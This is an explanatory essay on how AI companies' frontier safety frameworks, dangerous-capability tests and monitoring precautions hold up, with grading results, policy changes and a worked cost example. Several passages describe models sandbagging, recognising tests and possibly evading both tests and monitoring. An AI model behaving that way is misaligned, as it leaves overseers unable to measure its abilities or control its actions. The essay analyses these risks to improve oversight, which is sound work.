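*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

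Risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, was one of the lowest-scoring areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining it, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A developer who has not decided how much risk is acceptable can't calculate how reliable a test must be before a pass justifies release. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to set safety margins and to specify in advance which safeguards each threshold requires.

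The scores reflect the judgement of graders at SaferAI, a nonprofit, one of whom had helped write the standard they used. The graders assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. A young industry is also likely to score badly against nuclear power. But anyone who reads the frameworks can easily confirm that they are vague, as the graders found, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

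The grades apply to the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

### Ways a good result can mislead

Once a score determines whether a company can release a model, people have a reason to improve the score instead of the thing it measures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary gains in a model's ability as progress on safety because the model also scores higher on safety benchmarks.

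A company wants its model to score low on tests for dangerous abilities, and it can get a low score by not trying hard to draw those abilities out. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much, but a less honest company could leave out the same techniques on purpose. Outside testers with their own secret tasks would make that harder, if they had enough time and access.

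A pass can also mislead honest testers if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly with scale. If the models most able to cause harm are also the best at recognising tests, the miss rate will be highest for those models. In the example above, a pass would become worthless once the miss rate reached 40%, and the developer might not know the rate had risen that far.

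No test covers an ability that nobody thought to look for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because they concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and hacking. The thresholds also leave out some known risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company handled persuasion separately, through investigations of misuse and rules on political campaigning, and was still developing tests for sandbagging and self-replication. Companies can look for unexpected abilities by giving skilled people time to explore a model freely, but they may not find a rare ability before an attacker does.

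Even with better tests, a company may get a clear warning and carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

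Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it applies to every company, so if all of them accept it, no warning will stop any of them. The company does say it remains free to pause, and it has promised to follow some stricter rules if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

OpenAI's response to Astra shows that companies sometimes act. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. It accepted high costs and delays. However, it was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, so the test result alone may not have been enough to prompt the pause. OpenAI also decided on its own how long to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume.

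### Precautions that don't need a precise measurement

If a test can't reliably rule out that a model is dangerous, a company can apply some safeguards without waiting for the result. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

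OpenAI has introduced similar default precautions. It requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

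These rules still need some measurement, but much less. To apply OpenAI's monitoring rule, staff need to know whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, but not how much more capable it is or how long a task it can complete. A limit on pretraining loss would also be simple to apply, but it would miss abilities that come from post-training.

The earlier example can show what such a precaution is worth. Suppose that it costs 2 units for each model released and prevents 80% of the harm from a dangerous one. The developer can now release a model with the precaution, release it without, or hold it back. These are the expected costs if the developer always makes the best choice:

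| | No test | Test that misses 20% | Test that misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 10 | 6.4 | 10 |
| With the precaution available | 6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The precaution alone, at 6, is slightly better than the good test alone, at 6.4. Adding the precaution makes the good test less valuable, because a missed danger does less harm. But the poor test, which was worth nothing before, is now worth about half a unit, because the developer no longer has to hold back every model and a flag can change its decision. Precautions can therefore make unreliable tests more useful. The numbers would be worse if the precaution failed against the same models that the test missed, which could happen if a model were good at evading both tests and monitoring.

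Resilience similarly reduces the harm from whatever gets through, and it also protects people from models whose developers take no precautions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group of mostly Chinese researchers and companies with some international members, recommends different responses to different kinds of harm. For frequent harms that spread quickly, such as fraud, the priority is to respond fast and contain the damage. For harms that build up over a long time, the priority is to keep watching and adjust early. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report calls for tests before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down or return to an earlier version.

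That division seems right, because a society can recover from a wave of fraud and improve its defences before the next one, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. So resilience can't replace testing for the worst dangers. For the rest, countries still have a lot of basic work to do. The same group examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.
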